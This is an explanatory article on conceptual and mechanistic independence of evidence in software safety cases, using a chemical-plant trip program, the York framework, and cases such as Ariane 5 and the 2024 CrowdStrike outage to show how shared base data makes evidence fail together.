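# Conceptual and Mechanistic Independence of Evidence in Safety Arguments

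## Safety claims and the evidence offered for them

Conceptual independence and mechanistic independence are terms from software safety engineering that describe how two pieces of evidence for the same safety claim differ. Conceptually independent evidence rests on different theories, while mechanistically independent evidence comes from different applications of the same theory. Weaver, McDermid and Kelly of the University of York drew the distinction in *Software Safety Arguments* in 2002. They wanted developers to justify safety-critical software with evidence about the software itself, whatever standard the developers had followed in writing it. A safety claim usually rests on several pieces of evidence, and results that agree may support it much more strongly than one result alone, or hardly more.

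Such evidence usually belongs to a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management* (Kelly, 2003) describes the change in European regulation behind safety cases. Regulators had mostly asked for compliance with prescriptive codes, but they came to expect developers and operators to argue that their own systems were safe.

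Take a chemical plant with a computer whose only job is to shut the plant down. Its program reads the pressure in a vessel many times a second, and when the pressure passes a set limit it must send a trip signal, which closes the valves and stops the process. One claim in the plant's safety case is that the program never omits the trip signal when the pressure is over the limit. Omission is one of the failure classes that the York authors used, beside commission (an output nobody wanted), early output, late output and wrong value. The classes matter because their consequences differ so much. A needless trip costs some production, while a missing one may cost lives. (The claim here is absolute; many safety cases state a number instead, such as a probability of failure on demand, the chance that a protection system fails when called on.)

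*The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2015) divides an assurance case into a claim, the evidence, and a structured argument that the evidence is enough to establish the claim. Each step of the argument justifies a local claim from evidence or from smaller claims beneath it. For the trip program, an engineer might split the omission claim into two smaller claims, that no path through the trip routine skips the instruction that sends the signal and that the operating system always schedules the routine to run. The items of evidence are at the bottom of the structure, and each is a result offered for a claim. Weaver and colleagues normally want both direct and backing evidence there. A report on the paths through the routine is direct evidence. Records showing that the analysts examined the version now installed, and were competent to do so, are backing evidence, since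 they show only that the report is soundly based.

An item of evidence supports a claim only in combination with background beliefs. McCardel, Holloway and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Coherent View of Evidence in Safety Assurance*, use the example of a rock lying behind a broken window. The rock supports the conclusion that a rock broke the window only for someone who also believes it was not there beforehand. To expose these beliefs, they suggest imagining a well-informed opponent who accepts the item but denies the conclusion, and asking what else that opponent might believe. If the item is a clean test report on the trip program, the opponent might accept that the report is accurate but still think the claim is false, believing that the testers ran last month's version, that they had the wrong expected results, or that the fault shows up on readings nobody tried.

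### What testing, static analysis and formal verification can show

Testing, also called dynamic analysis, means running the program and judging its output. The oracle is whatever decides whether an output is correct, such as a person, a table of expected values or a second program. Here the testers feed simulated pressures into the shutdown computer and check that the trip signal appears whenever it should. The great advantage of testing is that the real program runs on a real machine. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) points out that testing can find flaws that analysis misses, because analysts typically have to make assumptions about the machine and those assumptions may be wrong.

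Testing cannot show that the untried cases are safe. With a physical structure, an engineer can often reason from a few measurements to the points in between, because physical behaviour tends to vary smoothly. Software lacks this continuity, so a program that trips correctly at 151 bar and at 153 bar may still fail at 152. Exhaustive testing would have to cover every combination of inputs and, if the program remembers anything from earlier runs, every sequence of them. This is impossible for most programs, though it may be feasible for a very small component, where it amounts to proof. Testers instead measure coverage, such as whether the tests have executed every statement or taken every branch, but tests that meet these measures can still miss bugs. The National Research Council cites a study of MC/DC, a burdensome coverage criterion from avionics, which found that meeting it does not ensure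 the detection of a class of bugs that static analysis finds easily. Hawkins and Kelly, in *A Structured Approach to Selecting and Justifying Software Safety Evidence*, also note that if someone has defined the required output incorrectly, the tests may pass although the required function is missing.

Static analysis examines the program without running it. For the trip program, a tool could draw up a control flow graph, a map of the orders in which the program's instructions can execute, and search it for any route from an over-limit reading to the end of the cycle that bypasses the instruction to trip. The search can cover every route on the map, including those no tester would think to try, but the result holds only for the program as the tool represents it. Hawkins and Kelly list the accuracy of the model and of the hardware assumptions as the main limits on analysis when the claim is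 that a required output always appears. Even if the search finds no such route, the compiler may have translated the program incorrectly, or the output relay may have rusted shut.

Formal verification is mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. The specification of the trip program might require that, for every sequence of readings, the program sends the trip signal before the cycle ends if the latest reading is over the limit. A proof covers all sequences without sampling, but it cannot show that the specification was the right one. The National Research Council separates the specification, which describes what happens at the software's interface (a reading comes in, a signal goes out), from the requirement, which concerns the physical world (the vessel does not burst). The link between the two depends on assumptions about sensors, valves and people, which plant experts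 have to confirm, usually by informal means.

The council's example of the gap is the Airbus A320 that overran the runway at Warsaw in September 1993. The software kept reverse thrust off unless both the left and the right landing gear were under compression, which the designers had taken to mean that the aircraft was on the ground. In heavy wind, on a wet runway, the aircraft slid for nine seconds before reverse thrust became available. The software met its specification, so a proof of correctness would have succeeded. The proof would not have protected the people on board, because the actual requirement was that reverse thrust should be unavailable only in the air.

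These methods have different limits, which is the usual reason for wanting more than one. The National Research Council holds that testing alone is very rarely enough for high dependability, but that nobody should regard a system as dependable without extensive testing, even after a mathematical proof of its correctness. It says that testing differs so much from analysis that it provides redundancy and can catch mistakes in the analysis. Whether it does so in a particular case depends first on how the two results relate to the claim.

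### Linked and convergent support

Philosophers of argument distinguish two ways in which several premises can support one conclusion. According to Hitchcock (2015), Stephen Thomas introduced the distinction in 1977. It is now a standard topic in textbooks, including Trudy Govier's *A Practical Study of Argument*. *Combining Software Evidence* (Weaver, Despotou and colleagues, 2005) adopted the distinction from Govier and applied it to safety claims. In linked support, each premise covers a different part of the claim, and the argument fails if any premise is removed. In convergent support, each premise addresses the whole claim by itself.

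The two halves of the omission claim form a linked argument. The path analysis establishes that the routine sends the signal whenever it runs, and a separate scheduling analysis establishes that it runs in every cycle. Neither analysis supports the claim without the other, but together they form one complete argument. A second argument could come from a long series of tests in which the installed computer received realistic pressures and tripped every time it should have. The tests and the combined analyses would then be convergent. Douglas Walton observed that convergent support is harder to refute. Showing that one premise is false is enough to refute a linked argument, whereas according to *Linked Argumentation*, a short reference article, each line of a convergent argument needs its own refutation.

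Only convergent support allows corroboration, where one result reduces the doubt left by another. In a linked argument, each added premise is one more thing that could be wrong. Suppose an assessor distrusts the path analysis because the tool is new. A flawless scheduling analysis would not reduce that distrust, because it concerns a different part of the claim. The tests can reduce it, because if the tool had missed a path that skips the trip instruction, one of the tests might have taken that path and failed, and none did.

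Classifying real evidence as linked or convergent takes some care. Two items that each cover half of a claim may not cover all of it together, because they may cover the same half, as York researchers warned in 2002. The same pair of results can also be linked in one safety case and convergent in another. Tests and a path analysis are linked if the tests fill a gap in the analysis by confirming its hardware assumptions, but convergent if the tests serve as a separate demonstration that the program trips. The theory offers limited help with borderline cases. Yu and Zenker (2022), in *Identifying Linked and Convergent Argument Structures*, call the problem of telling the patterns apart "unsolved" in their subtitle. The York researchers advise making each step of a safety argument wholly linked or wholly convergent, because readers can hardly tell which threads in a mixture are separate and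 which reinforce one another.

### Integrity levels, and independence of people

When Weaver and colleagues at York argued for convergent evidence, most software standards worked by integrity levels (in aviation, development assurance levels). A developer assigns the software a level according to how much depends on it, and the standard prescribes techniques for each level, with more demanding ones at higher levels. DO-178C, the current guidance for software on commercial aircraft, sets 71 objectives for the most critical software and 26 at Level D, by Rushby's (2017) count. Weaver and colleagues objected that completing the prescribed work does not necessarily show quantitatively that the software has reached its level. They therefore proposed instead that at least two independent items of evidence should support any safety-critical claim, and that the two should at least rest on different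 theories. For a claim that is only safety-related, they would accept a single item, reasoning that more than one such claim has to fail before a hazard arises.

Opinion on integrity levels remains divided. The National Research Council wrote that some certification schemes imply a failure rate below one in a billion hours for software developed at their highest levels, and that such claims "have no scientific basis". But Rushby pointed out in 2015 that modern airliners are extraordinarily safe and that nobody had traced a serious incident to faulty software, though some had been traced to faulty requirements. That record supports the aviation guidance but does not show which of the 71 objectives are responsible for it, and Rushby doubts how far it applies to new kinds of system and new methods of assurance.

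Many standards already require independence, but of people rather than of evidence. In DO-178C, 33 of the 71 objectives at Level A must be met "with independence", compared with 5 of the 26 at Level D. This means that someone other than an item's developer must check it. There are good reasons to want this, since Hawkins and Kelly's list of what can go wrong in producing a set of test results includes the developers also doing the testing, which can undermine confidence in the results.

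Independence of people protects the quality of a single item of evidence, but it does not make two items different in kind. If a second team from another company repeats the tests on the trip program with the same simulated pressures and the same table of expected results, a mistake in the table will mislead both teams. Conversely, if one engineer runs both the tests and the path analysis, the safety case lacks independence of people, but the two results still come from very different methods. Hawkins and Kelly treat these matters separately. They consider separate teams under the trustworthiness of an item, and they use several types of evidence to make up for the limits of each type, which works only if the added evidence can do something the existing evidence cannot.

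Wagner (2013), in *The corroboration paradox*, gives a formal condition for success. Let H be a hypothesis and let E₁ and E₂ be two items that each make H more probable. They corroborate each other if

P(H | E₁ and E₂) > P(H | E₁) and P(H | E₁ and E₂) > P(H | E₂).

Linked items can meet this condition just by covering more of the claim between them, so the condition tests corroboration, in the sense used here, only when each item addresses the whole of H. Even then, two items that each support H can fail the condition. For example, the chance that a fair die shows a one or a two is 1/3. Learning that it shows a one or a three raises that chance to 1/2, and so does learning that it shows a two or a three. But together the two items imply that the die shows a three, which reduces the chance to zero.

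Safety evidence will rarely fail so neatly. More likely, a repeated test series will produce a second report that agrees with the first but hardly changes the probability that the safety claim is true. An assessor who has a clean path analysis of the trip program and then receives a clean test report needs to know whether the report also adds little, and so must ask when a second favourable result adds something that the first did not.

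## What conceptual and mechanistic independence mean

In 2002 Weaver and colleagues assessed independence by looking at how developers produce each result. It was one of three characteristics they used to judge whether the evidence for a claim was sufficient. Relevance is the extent to which an item of evidence addresses the claim directly. Coverage is the proportion of the claim that the item addresses, so an analysis of two of the four hardware resources on which a component depends has 50% coverage. Independence is the extent to which different items "follow diverse approaches" in supporting the same claim. They compared a lack of independence to common cause failure, in which one event disables several components meant to back each other up, as when a flood stops both a pump and its spare.

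### The definitions, the ranking and the two-item rule

Two approaches are conceptually independent if they rest on different underlying theories. Weaver and colleagues give the example of static and dynamic analysis, because only dynamic analysis involves running the program. Two approaches are mechanistically independent if they apply the same underlying theory in different ways. Weaver and colleagues illustrate this with testing on a host computer with a coverage analyser and testing on the target hardware. The host is an ordinary computer in the developers' office, and the target is the machine that will do the job, such as the shutdown computer in the chemical plant. A coverage analyser records which parts of the program the tests execute, so the host tests show how much of the trip program the testers have exercised, while the target tests show how it behaves on the real processor.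 Both kinds of testing apply the same theory, because the testers run the program on some readings and draw a conclusion about the readings they did not try.

"As a general rule", the authors wrote, conceptual independence is more significant than mechanistic independence. This gives four levels, from the strongest to the weakest:

1. conceptual and mechanistic independence
2. conceptual but not mechanistic independence
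3. mechanistic but not conceptual independence
4. no independence

They gave no argument for this order, but the reasoning is probably that every application of a theory shares the theory's weaknesses. A path analysis can help with the readings nobody tried, while a second test set-up does little about them.

The rule that a safety-critical claim needs at least two independent items of evidence builds on the ranking. Weaver and colleagues preferred pairs with both kinds of independence and set conceptual independence as the minimum. Host tests and target tests of the trip program would therefore not satisfy the rule, however thorough they were. A modest test series and a path analysis would satisfy it, because the rule sets no standard for the strength of each item. Weaver and colleagues left strength to be judged by relevance and coverage, and perhaps by a further characteristic, "thoroughness"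 or "integrity", which they were still investigating.

The minimum applies only to evidence that the software satisfies its safety requirements. Evidence that the requirements were complete and accurate, and that the developers had tracked them through every stage of the work, was also expected but did not have to be conceptually independent. A proof and a set of tests based on the same mistaken specification, like that of the Airbus at Warsaw, could therefore satisfy the two-item rule without revealing the mistake.

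The rule also suits some claims better than others. Developers may argue that a hazardous failure is absent, that its probability is acceptably low, or that the system detects and handles it. Tests and static analysis can each address the whole claim that a failure is absent. To show that its probability is low, Weaver and colleagues suggest testing together with an analysis of the distribution of inputs. The two are linked, since the tests count failures and the analysis shows whether the test inputs resemble those in real use. Developers have few options for a conceptually different second argument for this claim, because a path analysis does not yield a failure rate.

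### From a ranking to levels of assurance

The ranking places one kind of pair above another but doesn't measure how much either is worth. *A Pragmatic Approach to Reasoning about the Assurance of Safety Arguments* (Weaver, Fenn and Kelly, 2004), a paper from a 2003 workshop, proposed a way to express how much confidence a safety argument deserves. Graydon's *Uncertainty and Confidence in Safety Logic* describes the method, drawing also on Weaver's doctoral thesis. Each claim and item of evidence has a safety assurance level, which in Weaver's example ranges from 1 (the weakest) to 4. Developers first set a target level for the top claim, based on how serious the consequences would be if the system did not meet that claim. They then work down the argument, setting a target for each smaller claim and planned item of evidence. Once the evidence exists, they work back up and check that each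 step provides the required confidence.

Weaver supplied tables for these steps, one for convergent support and one for linked support. Under these tables, two conceptually diverse premises at level 3 support a conclusion at level 4. So if the path analysis and the test report for the trip program had each reached level 3, the developers could claim level 4 for the conclusion that the program never omits the signal.

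Graydon points out that Weaver offered no evidence that the tables are sound. Weaver presented them as one possible scheme, to be used only with further justification. Graydon has a similar doubt about IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems. The standard allows developers to combine two independent implementations of a function at one integrity level and claim the next level up. He found the idea intuitive but knew of no evidence that it is valid wherever the standard applies.

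The assurance levels are harder still to test because they have no fixed scale. Suppose each level stood for a tenfold reduction in doubt. Two items at level 3 would then justify level 4 only if the test report were misleading in at most one in ten of the cases where the path analysis was misleading, which an experiment could in principle check. Without a scale, it is hard to say what observation would count against the table.

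Weaver avoided using probabilities. The obvious alternative, a Bayesian belief network, is a diagram in which each claim and item of evidence has a table of conditional probabilities. According to Graydon, Weaver objected that this approach requires a conditional probability for every relation between premises and conclusions, that judgments about the strength of an inference are inherently subjective, and that the tables tend to obscure the structure of the argument. The wish to avoid probabilities may also explain why the York definitions refer to theories, since an assessor can see that two methods differ in kind without knowing how often they fail together.

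Weaver and colleagues demonstrated their approach with an industrial case study from aerospace. Such a case study can show that engineers are able to apply the levels. To show that level 4 arguments are right more often than level 3 arguments, someone would have to follow many arguments and find out which conclusions were false.

By 2005 Weaver and colleagues were using independence, relevance and the type of support to determine how much assurance each item of evidence must provide. Whether an item provides that much depends on its trustworthiness, which they judged by factors such as the number of faults in the evidence, the level of review, the quality of the tools and the competence of the people involved. Some defects, such as analysing the wrong version of the program, reduce an item's assurance to zero.

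Menon, Hawkins and McDermid, also writing from York, returned to trustworthiness and independence in 2009. They gave the example of rerunning a test suite, which adds almost nothing. They also considered low trustworthiness especially damaging when independence is low as well. If two items each have a 1% chance of being misleading, the chance that both mislead is 0.01% when they are independent and 1% when they always mislead together, a difference of about one percentage point. If each has a 30% chance, the figures are 9% and 30%, a difference of 21 points. Dependence therefore weakens the case more when the first item is doubtful, which is also when an assessor most needs a second one.

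The meaning of "reinforcement" in these papers changed between 2002 and 2009. In 2002 it meant evidence that lets developers extrapolate from the direct evidence to a higher integrity requirement than the direct evidence could meet alone. Weaver and colleagues' example was historical data on the safety of systems currently in service. They did not use the word for corroboration between two independent items of evidence.

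### What counts as one theory

To apply the two-item rule, an assessor must decide whether two methods rest on the same theory, but the York paper does not define "underlying theory". Its example of static and dynamic analysis suggests one criterion, whether the method involves running the program. Another possible criterion is the style of reasoning. Testers infer from a sample of runs, while static analysts deduce what must happen from a model of the program. Testing and path analysis rest on different theories under both criteria, so the York example cannot be used to choose between the criteria.

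Fuzzing and requirements-based testing are at most mechanistically independent. Fuzzing runs a program on large numbers of automatically generated inputs, many of them malformed, usually to look for crashes. In requirements-based testing, engineers derive the inputs and expected outputs from the stated requirements. Both methods run the program and generalise from a sample, so they count as one theory by either criterion.

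For the omission claim, at least, it seems right to treat the two methods as one theory, even though they can go wrong in different ways. A mistake in the table of expected results would affect the requirements-based tests but not a fuzzer, which has no such table. However, a fuzzer that detects only crashes hardly addresses the omission claim, because a program can fail to trip without crashing. The testers could give the fuzzer a rule for deciding when a trip signal is due, but they would probably take that rule from the same requirements, and then a mistake in the requirements would affect both methods.

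It is harder to decide whether abstract interpretation and proof are conceptually independent. Abstract interpretation is a form of static analysis that calculates with approximations, such as a range of pressures instead of a single pressure, so that one calculation covers every possible run. Both methods deduce what a program must do from a mathematical account of the programming language, without running the program. Although abstract interpretation has a substantial mathematical theory of its own, treating that as enough would make a great many pairs of static techniques conceptually independent, and the minimum in the two-item rule would then require very little. Both methods also rely on much the same assumptions, in particular that the compiler and the processor behave as described in the mathematical account. If that assumption is false, both can be wrong together, so it is safer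 to count them as one theory too.

The criteria give different answers for code inspection, in which an engineer reads the code. Inspection does not run the program, so by the first criterion it belongs with static analysis. But an engineer reading the trip routine uses knowledge of what the program is for, rather than deducing its behaviour from a formal model. The engineer may notice that someone has entered the pressure limit in the wrong units, which a path analysis would not detect. If the criterion is the style of reasoning, inspection and path analysis are conceptually independent. The York definitions do not settle the case, and a developer who needs a second item of evidence for a critical claim has an interest in counting the two as independent.

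Even where the classification is clear, the ranking can be wrong for a particular fault. Suppose that the compiler for the shutdown computer wrongly removes the instruction to trip. Host tests use a different compiler, and a path analysis of the source code does not examine the compiler's output, so this conceptually independent pair would miss the fault. Host tests and target tests are only mechanistically independent, but the first target test that called for a trip would reveal it. Analysts could close the gap by examining the object code that the compiler produces, an option Weaver and colleagues mention for claims about timing. A general rule can have exceptions, but an assessor has to consider which faults are plausible before relying on it in a given case.

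### Whether there are really four levels

Weaver and colleagues give no example of evidence with conceptual but not mechanistic independence, and it is not obvious what would qualify. By their definition, mechanistically different approaches implement the same underlying theory. Read literally, this means two items based on different theories can never be mechanistically independent. The strongest level of independence, which they prefer for safety-critical claims, would then be impossible.

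On a looser reading, two items are mechanistically independent whenever people produce them by different means. A pair can then reach the strongest level, which requires both kinds of independence. But conceptually different techniques, such as testing and static analysis, always involve different means, so every conceptually independent pair would reach that level. On either reading, only three of the four levels are possible.

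All four levels survive if mechanistic independence concerns the tools and equipment behind each item. The trip program could then provide an example of each:

| Level | Possible pair of items |
|---|---|
| Conceptual and mechanistic | A path analysis and a test series, produced with unrelated tools |
| Conceptual but not mechanistic | A path analysis and a test series whose inputs come from the same analysis tool |
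| Mechanistic but not conceptual | Tests on the host and tests on the target |
| None | The same tests, run twice on the same machine |

This reading departs from the literal definition, but it explains why the authors prefer evidence with both kinds of independence. If the analysis tool misreads the program, it may overlook a path in the analysis and also fail to generate a test for that path. The two results would then agree because of the same mistake, even though only one came from running the program. The authors warn of much the same danger when both items rely on incorrect base data, such as a control flow graph. It is therefore doubtful that a pair with shared tools should always rank above two well-separated sets of tests.

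### Different theories and separate errors

Philosophers of science have examined a similar idea called robustness, the view that a hypothesis is more likely to be true when diverse kinds of evidence confirm it. *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, by Stegenga and Tarun Menon (not the Menon of the York paper), distinguishes two kinds of independence that robustness arguments use. Lines of evidence have ontic independence if they depend on different materials, assumptions or theories. Probabilistic independence concerns how the results bear on one another's probability. Stegenga and Menon argue that ontic independence, as usually understood, is not enough to justify such an argument, though many people assume it is.

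Conceptual independence is a form of ontic independence, so the objection applies to it too. Suppose the claim is that the trip signal always appears within 10 milliseconds of an over-limit reading. In the tests, every response takes between 1 and 2 milliseconds. A static timing analysis concludes that every response must take between 3 and 6 milliseconds. Either result alone would comfortably support the claim, and York's own example treats the two methods as resting on different theories. But the results contradict each other. Perhaps the testers ran a different version, or the analysts modelled the wrong processor. An assessor who sees both sets of figures may reasonably have less confidence in the claim than after seeing only one, but would not notice the problem if the two reports were only marked "pass".

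Different theories are not strictly necessary either. Two test series may share few errors if separate teams derive the expected results from separate sources and choose the inputs in different ways. Both are still subject to the general limits of testing, but those limits may matter little for some claims, such as one about a very small component with few possible inputs.

Hawkins and Kelly hold that the only way to determine whether evidence is sufficient is to consider how well it can address specific, explicit claims. To judge independence this way, one would list what could make the path analysis wrong about the omission claim, then ask whether any of those things could also make the tests wrong. The answer might differ for a claim about late output, even with the same two methods, and a fixed ranking of methods cannot account for that difference.

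The York definition still has the practical advantage that developers can use it before any evidence exists. Weaver and colleagues intended developers to work out from the safety argument which evidence they would need, then plan verification around it. At that stage nobody knows how often a path analysis and a test series will both give wrong results, but they are clearly different kinds of method. Conceptual independence is best understood as a rough prediction, based on the kind of method, that two items of evidence will not share their errors.

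### The validation that the York authors called for

Weaver and colleagues at York had not tested this prediction by 2002. They called their views unconventional, invited critical review, and named validation as the most important work still to do. They planned to compare their framework directly with existing software safety standards. They were also applying it in an aerospace project, to specify the safety evidence that subcontractors had to produce, and in work for the European Space Agency. They expected the agency to run comparative experiments if the current phase of that work succeeded.

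Britain's aviation regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority, had already based SW01, its software standard for air traffic service equipment, on an early version of the ideas. This shows that the ideas had influence, but the regulator may have adopted them without testing them. The planned comparison with other standards would also have tested the ranking only indirectly, because the framework might have done well because of its focus on hazards or its demand for coverage rather than conceptual independence.

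The 2005 paper by Weaver and colleagues contains no results from the planned experiments and describes the assessment of individual items of evidence as ongoing research. The 2009 paper, like the 2002 paper, states the ranking without data. About a decade after the first paper, Graydon reported that other researchers had elaborated Weaver's ideas but had not produced a validated, repeatable procedure for assigning an assurance level to a piece of evidence. He found little evidence that any existing way of describing confidence in safety claims, including the probabilistic methods Weaver had rejected, was fit for its purpose.

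Graydon proposed an experiment that would at least test whether assessors agree. Researchers would randomly divide volunteer safety experts into two groups and give everyone the same certification evidence. One group would estimate its confidence in the main safety claim with a Bayesian belief network, and the other with a simpler scheme such as assurance levels. The researchers would then compare agreement within each group. As Graydon notes, disagreement would show that some estimates are wrong, but assessors can also agree on a wrong estimate, so even a good result for assurance levels would not test the ranking. A direct test would apply pairs of methods to programs with known faults and count the faults that both methods in each pair miss.

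## How shared base data makes two items of evidence fail together

Two methods based on different theories can still miss the same fault if both start from the same wrong base data, the input on which an item of evidence relies. Weaver and colleagues give the example of an incorrect control flow graph but do not work through it. The chemical plant's trip program shows how such a graph could cause both methods to miss the same fault.

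### A control flow graph with a missing path

Suppose each cycle of the trip routine has five steps:

1. Read the pressure.
2. Calculate how far the pressure has risen since the last reading, for the operators' log.
3. If the pressure is over the limit, go to step 4. Otherwise go to step 5.
4. Send the trip signal.
5. Close the cycle and wait for the next reading.

Step 2 stores the rise in a small variable. If the pressure jumps by more than the variable can hold, the computer raises an exception, which interrupts the normal order of instructions when an operation fails. The programmer has made every exception end the cycle, so the computer skips from step 2 to step 5. The routine therefore sends no signal in a violent surge, when the plant most needs to shut down.

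The tool that draws the control flow graph ignores exceptions. Its graph contains the connections 1–2, 2–3, 3–4, 3–5 and 4–5, but not 2–5.

An analyst uses the tool to list every route from step 1 to step 5 and finds two. One passes through step 4, where the routine sends the trip signal. The other goes directly from step 3 to step 5, and only readings within the limit can follow it. The analyst concludes that no over-limit reading can reach the end of the cycle without a trip signal, which is correct for the program in the graph.

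The testers use the same graph to decide when they have tested enough. They aim to take every connection at least once, and two readings are enough for that, one below the limit and one above it. To be thorough, they try 200 more, raising the simulated pressure gradually, as it rises in normal operation. The computer trips every time it should, and the coverage report shows 100%. Counting executed steps would not reveal the missing path either, because it has no steps of its own, and the tests have already run steps 2 and 5 many times, though never one directly after the other.

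The safety case now has a clean path analysis and a clean test report. They are conceptually independent by the York definition and satisfy the two-item rule, yet the claim is false.

The wrong graph undermined the path analysis more than the tests. The analysis tool searched only the graph, so it could not have found the fault, whereas a test with a single sudden surge would have exposed it. Every test result was correct, and the error in the graph affected only the estimate of how complete the tests were. Testers who distrusted the coverage figure might have gone on to try a surge.

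Real coverage tools do leave exceptions out. JaCoCo, a tool for Java, excludes exception handling from the branches it counts (*Coverage Counters*), and gcovr has an option to ignore branches that only an exception can take (*Frequently Asked Questions*). Marc Hoffmann of JaCoCo explained in reply to a user's question that an exception can divert the program at almost any instruction, and that measuring after every instruction would make the tool useless for most projects (Martin, *Visualizing exceptions*, 2025). JaCoCo does add some measuring points between lines of code, which according to its *Control Flow Analysis for Java Methods* limits the effect of unexpected exceptions on the coverage figures.

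Graphs also miss paths at indirect calls, where the program decides while running which function to call. In *When Static Reachability Says No*, Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski (2026) examined call graphs, which show the functions that each function can call. They used a static analysis tool to identify unreachable functions in two Python programs, then ran the programs. The tool classified 123 of asciinema's 134 functions as unreachable, but the program executed 113 of them. Sublist3r executed 19 of the 24 functions classified as unreachable. One missing call can hide many functions, because the graph also loses everything that the program reaches only through that call. Adding four missing calls to asciinema's graph made 50 of the 113 functions reachable.

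These figures show that a call graph can be badly incomplete and still look complete. They do not show how often call graphs are wrong in general, because the programs were chosen for having a tool-generated graph that disagreed with one other researchers had drawn by hand, and because Python is harder to analyse than the restricted languages common in safety-critical work.

### Other inputs that items of evidence share

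Most safety evidence depends on several inputs that could mislead more than one method. The examples in the table are for the trip program.

| Shared input | Possible error | Evidence it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements and specification | The pressure limit is 10 bar too high | Requirements-based tests, formal verification, inspection against the specification |
| Hazard list | Nobody has listed a trip signal that appears and then stops too soon | Fault tree analysis, tests aimed at the listed hazards |
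| Oracle | The table of expected results shows no trip where one is due | Every test series judged by the table, and a proof if its specification came from the same table |
| Tool or compiler | The analysis tool skips a statement, or the compiler removes one | Path analysis and tests generated by the same tool; path analysis and proof of the source code |
| Software version | Everyone received last month's version | All methods |
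| Model of the environment | The simulated pressure never rises suddenly | Simulation tests, and any analysis or proof that assumes the same maximum rise |
| Expected pattern of use | The plant restarts every day, not once a year as planned | Statistical tests, analysis of the input distribution |

The rows can overlap. Testers often derive the oracle from the specification, for example, so a single mistake may appear in both.

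The 2005 paper by Weaver and colleagues gives a safety argument for an industrial press. It supports one claim, about the press closing unexpectedly, with both hazard-directed tests and a fault tree analysis, which works backwards from a dangerous event to its possible causes. The two methods are very different, but the argument they support covers only the software hazards that someone has identified. If a hazard is missing from the hazard list, the analysts draw no tree for it and the testers do not aim a test at it.

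A missing description of the environment contributed to the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket, which broke up about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence in June 1996. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), the inquiry board's report, traced the loss to an exception in the navigation software, which had been taken almost unchanged from Ariane 4. The software failed to convert the horizontal bias value from one number format to another, and the navigation unit shut down as its specification required. The backup unit ran the same software and failed too.

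Either analysis or testing could have found this fault. Analysts examined every operation that could raise an exception and found seven variables at risk. They protected four and left the other three, including the horizontal bias, unprotected because they believed that physical limits or a large safety margin would keep the values in range. The board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to check this. No one tested the unit with the Ariane 5 trajectory either, although a ground test with simulated flight signals would have exposed the failure.

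The project partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's specification. The board called this the main explanation for the missing test. The omission seems likely to have caused the mistake about the variables too, since the analysts needed the trajectory to see that the margin was too small, but the board did not say so outright.

Unchecked data sometimes explains only part of a joint failure. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes how an update to the company's security software crashed Windows computers on 19 July 2024. A definitions file listed 21 inputs for one type of detection rule, but the program supplied only 20. The company's validator checked new rules against the definitions file and accepted them. The tests also passed, because the testers' rules accepted any value for the 21st input, so the program never had to read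 it. A stress test and several earlier releases succeeded for the same reason. The first rule to require a particular value made the program read beyond the end of its inputs and crash.

The file gave the correct number, and the company later changed the program to supply 21 inputs. The validator checked the new rules as if the program already supplied that many, so it accepted them. The tests missed the fault because of a separate weakness in how the testers had filled in the last field. Trying a specific value there could have exposed the missing input.

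### The limit that shared data sets

A simple calculation shows how much a shared input can matter. Suppose the trip routine can omit the signal, and call an item of evidence misleading if it reports success anyway. Let c be the probability that an error in the shared data hides this fault, and assume both items are then misleading. If the data does not hide the fault, the path analysis is misleading with probability a and the tests with probability b, independently.

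Both items can mislead in two ways. The data may hide the fault, with probability c. Or the data may be sound, with probability 1 − c, and both methods fail for their own reasons, with probability ab. Adding these gives

P(both mislead) = c + (1 − c)ab.

For example, if c is 0.02 and a and b are both 0.05, the result is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0025, or about 0.0225.

Each item's overall chance of misleading is c + (1 − c)a, which is 0.069 here. Past records of either method would tend to show this rate, because they would include the failures caused by bad data. An assessor who did not know about the shared data would treat the items as independent, multiply 0.069 by itself, and get 0.0048 for the chance that both mislead, when the true figure is nearly five times as high.

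Better methods can do little to reduce the probability that both items mislead, which is never lower than c because (1 − c)ab cannot be negative. If the testers became a tenth as likely to miss a fault when the data is sound, so that b fell to 0.005, the probability would fall only from 0.0225 to 0.0202. Even if both methods were perfect whenever the data was sound, it would still be 0.02.

The limit can matter even when errors in the data are rare, because ab is the product of two small numbers. In this example ab is 0.0025, so the shared data becomes the main source of joint failure once c is above about 1 in 400. Developers may find it hard to estimate c that precisely, but they can often judge whether an input is likely to be that reliable. Because c applies to cases where the program has a fault, it may be higher than the graph tool's general error rate. The programmers may have overlooked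 the fault because they were looking at the same incomplete graph.

The assumption that wrong data always misleads both items is pessimistic for the trip program, because the testers might have tried a surge by chance. If m is the probability that both methods miss a fault hidden by the data, the formula becomes cm + (1 − c)ab, which is about 0.0125 when m is one half. Testers can reduce m, and so bring the result below c, by relying less on the shared data, for example by choosing some inputs without using the graph. When the mistake is in requirements that both items use as their standard, m may be very close to 1.

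### Checking the data instead of adding another analysis

Shared data does harm only when it is wrong. If the control flow graph of the trip routine had included the exception, using it for both items would have done no harm. The analyst would have found the route from step 2 to step 5, and the testers would have had to explain why no test took that connection.

The direction of the error also matters. If the graph contained a route that the program cannot take, the path analysis might raise a false alarm, and the testers would try and fail to cover the route. Either problem would be a reason to recheck the graph, but a missing route causes neither.

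A more precise graph is therefore not always better. To make a graph more precise, tool developers try to remove routes that cannot occur. *Call Graph Soundness in Android Static Analysis* (2024) found that, in the tools it compared, more precise algorithms missed more of the methods that the apps ran. A more precise tool might seem better because it produces fewer false alarms, while increasing c.

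Developers with time for one more task might add a third analysis or check the shared data. The table continues the example, assuming that the third analysis has the same 0.05 chance of misleading and that developers correct any error the check finds.

| Additional work | Probability that every item misleads |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0225 |
| Third analysis, using the same data | 0.0201 |
| Check that finds half of the errors in the data | 0.0125 |
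| Check that finds 90% of the errors in the data | 0.0045 |
| Third item that does not use the data at all | 0.0011 |

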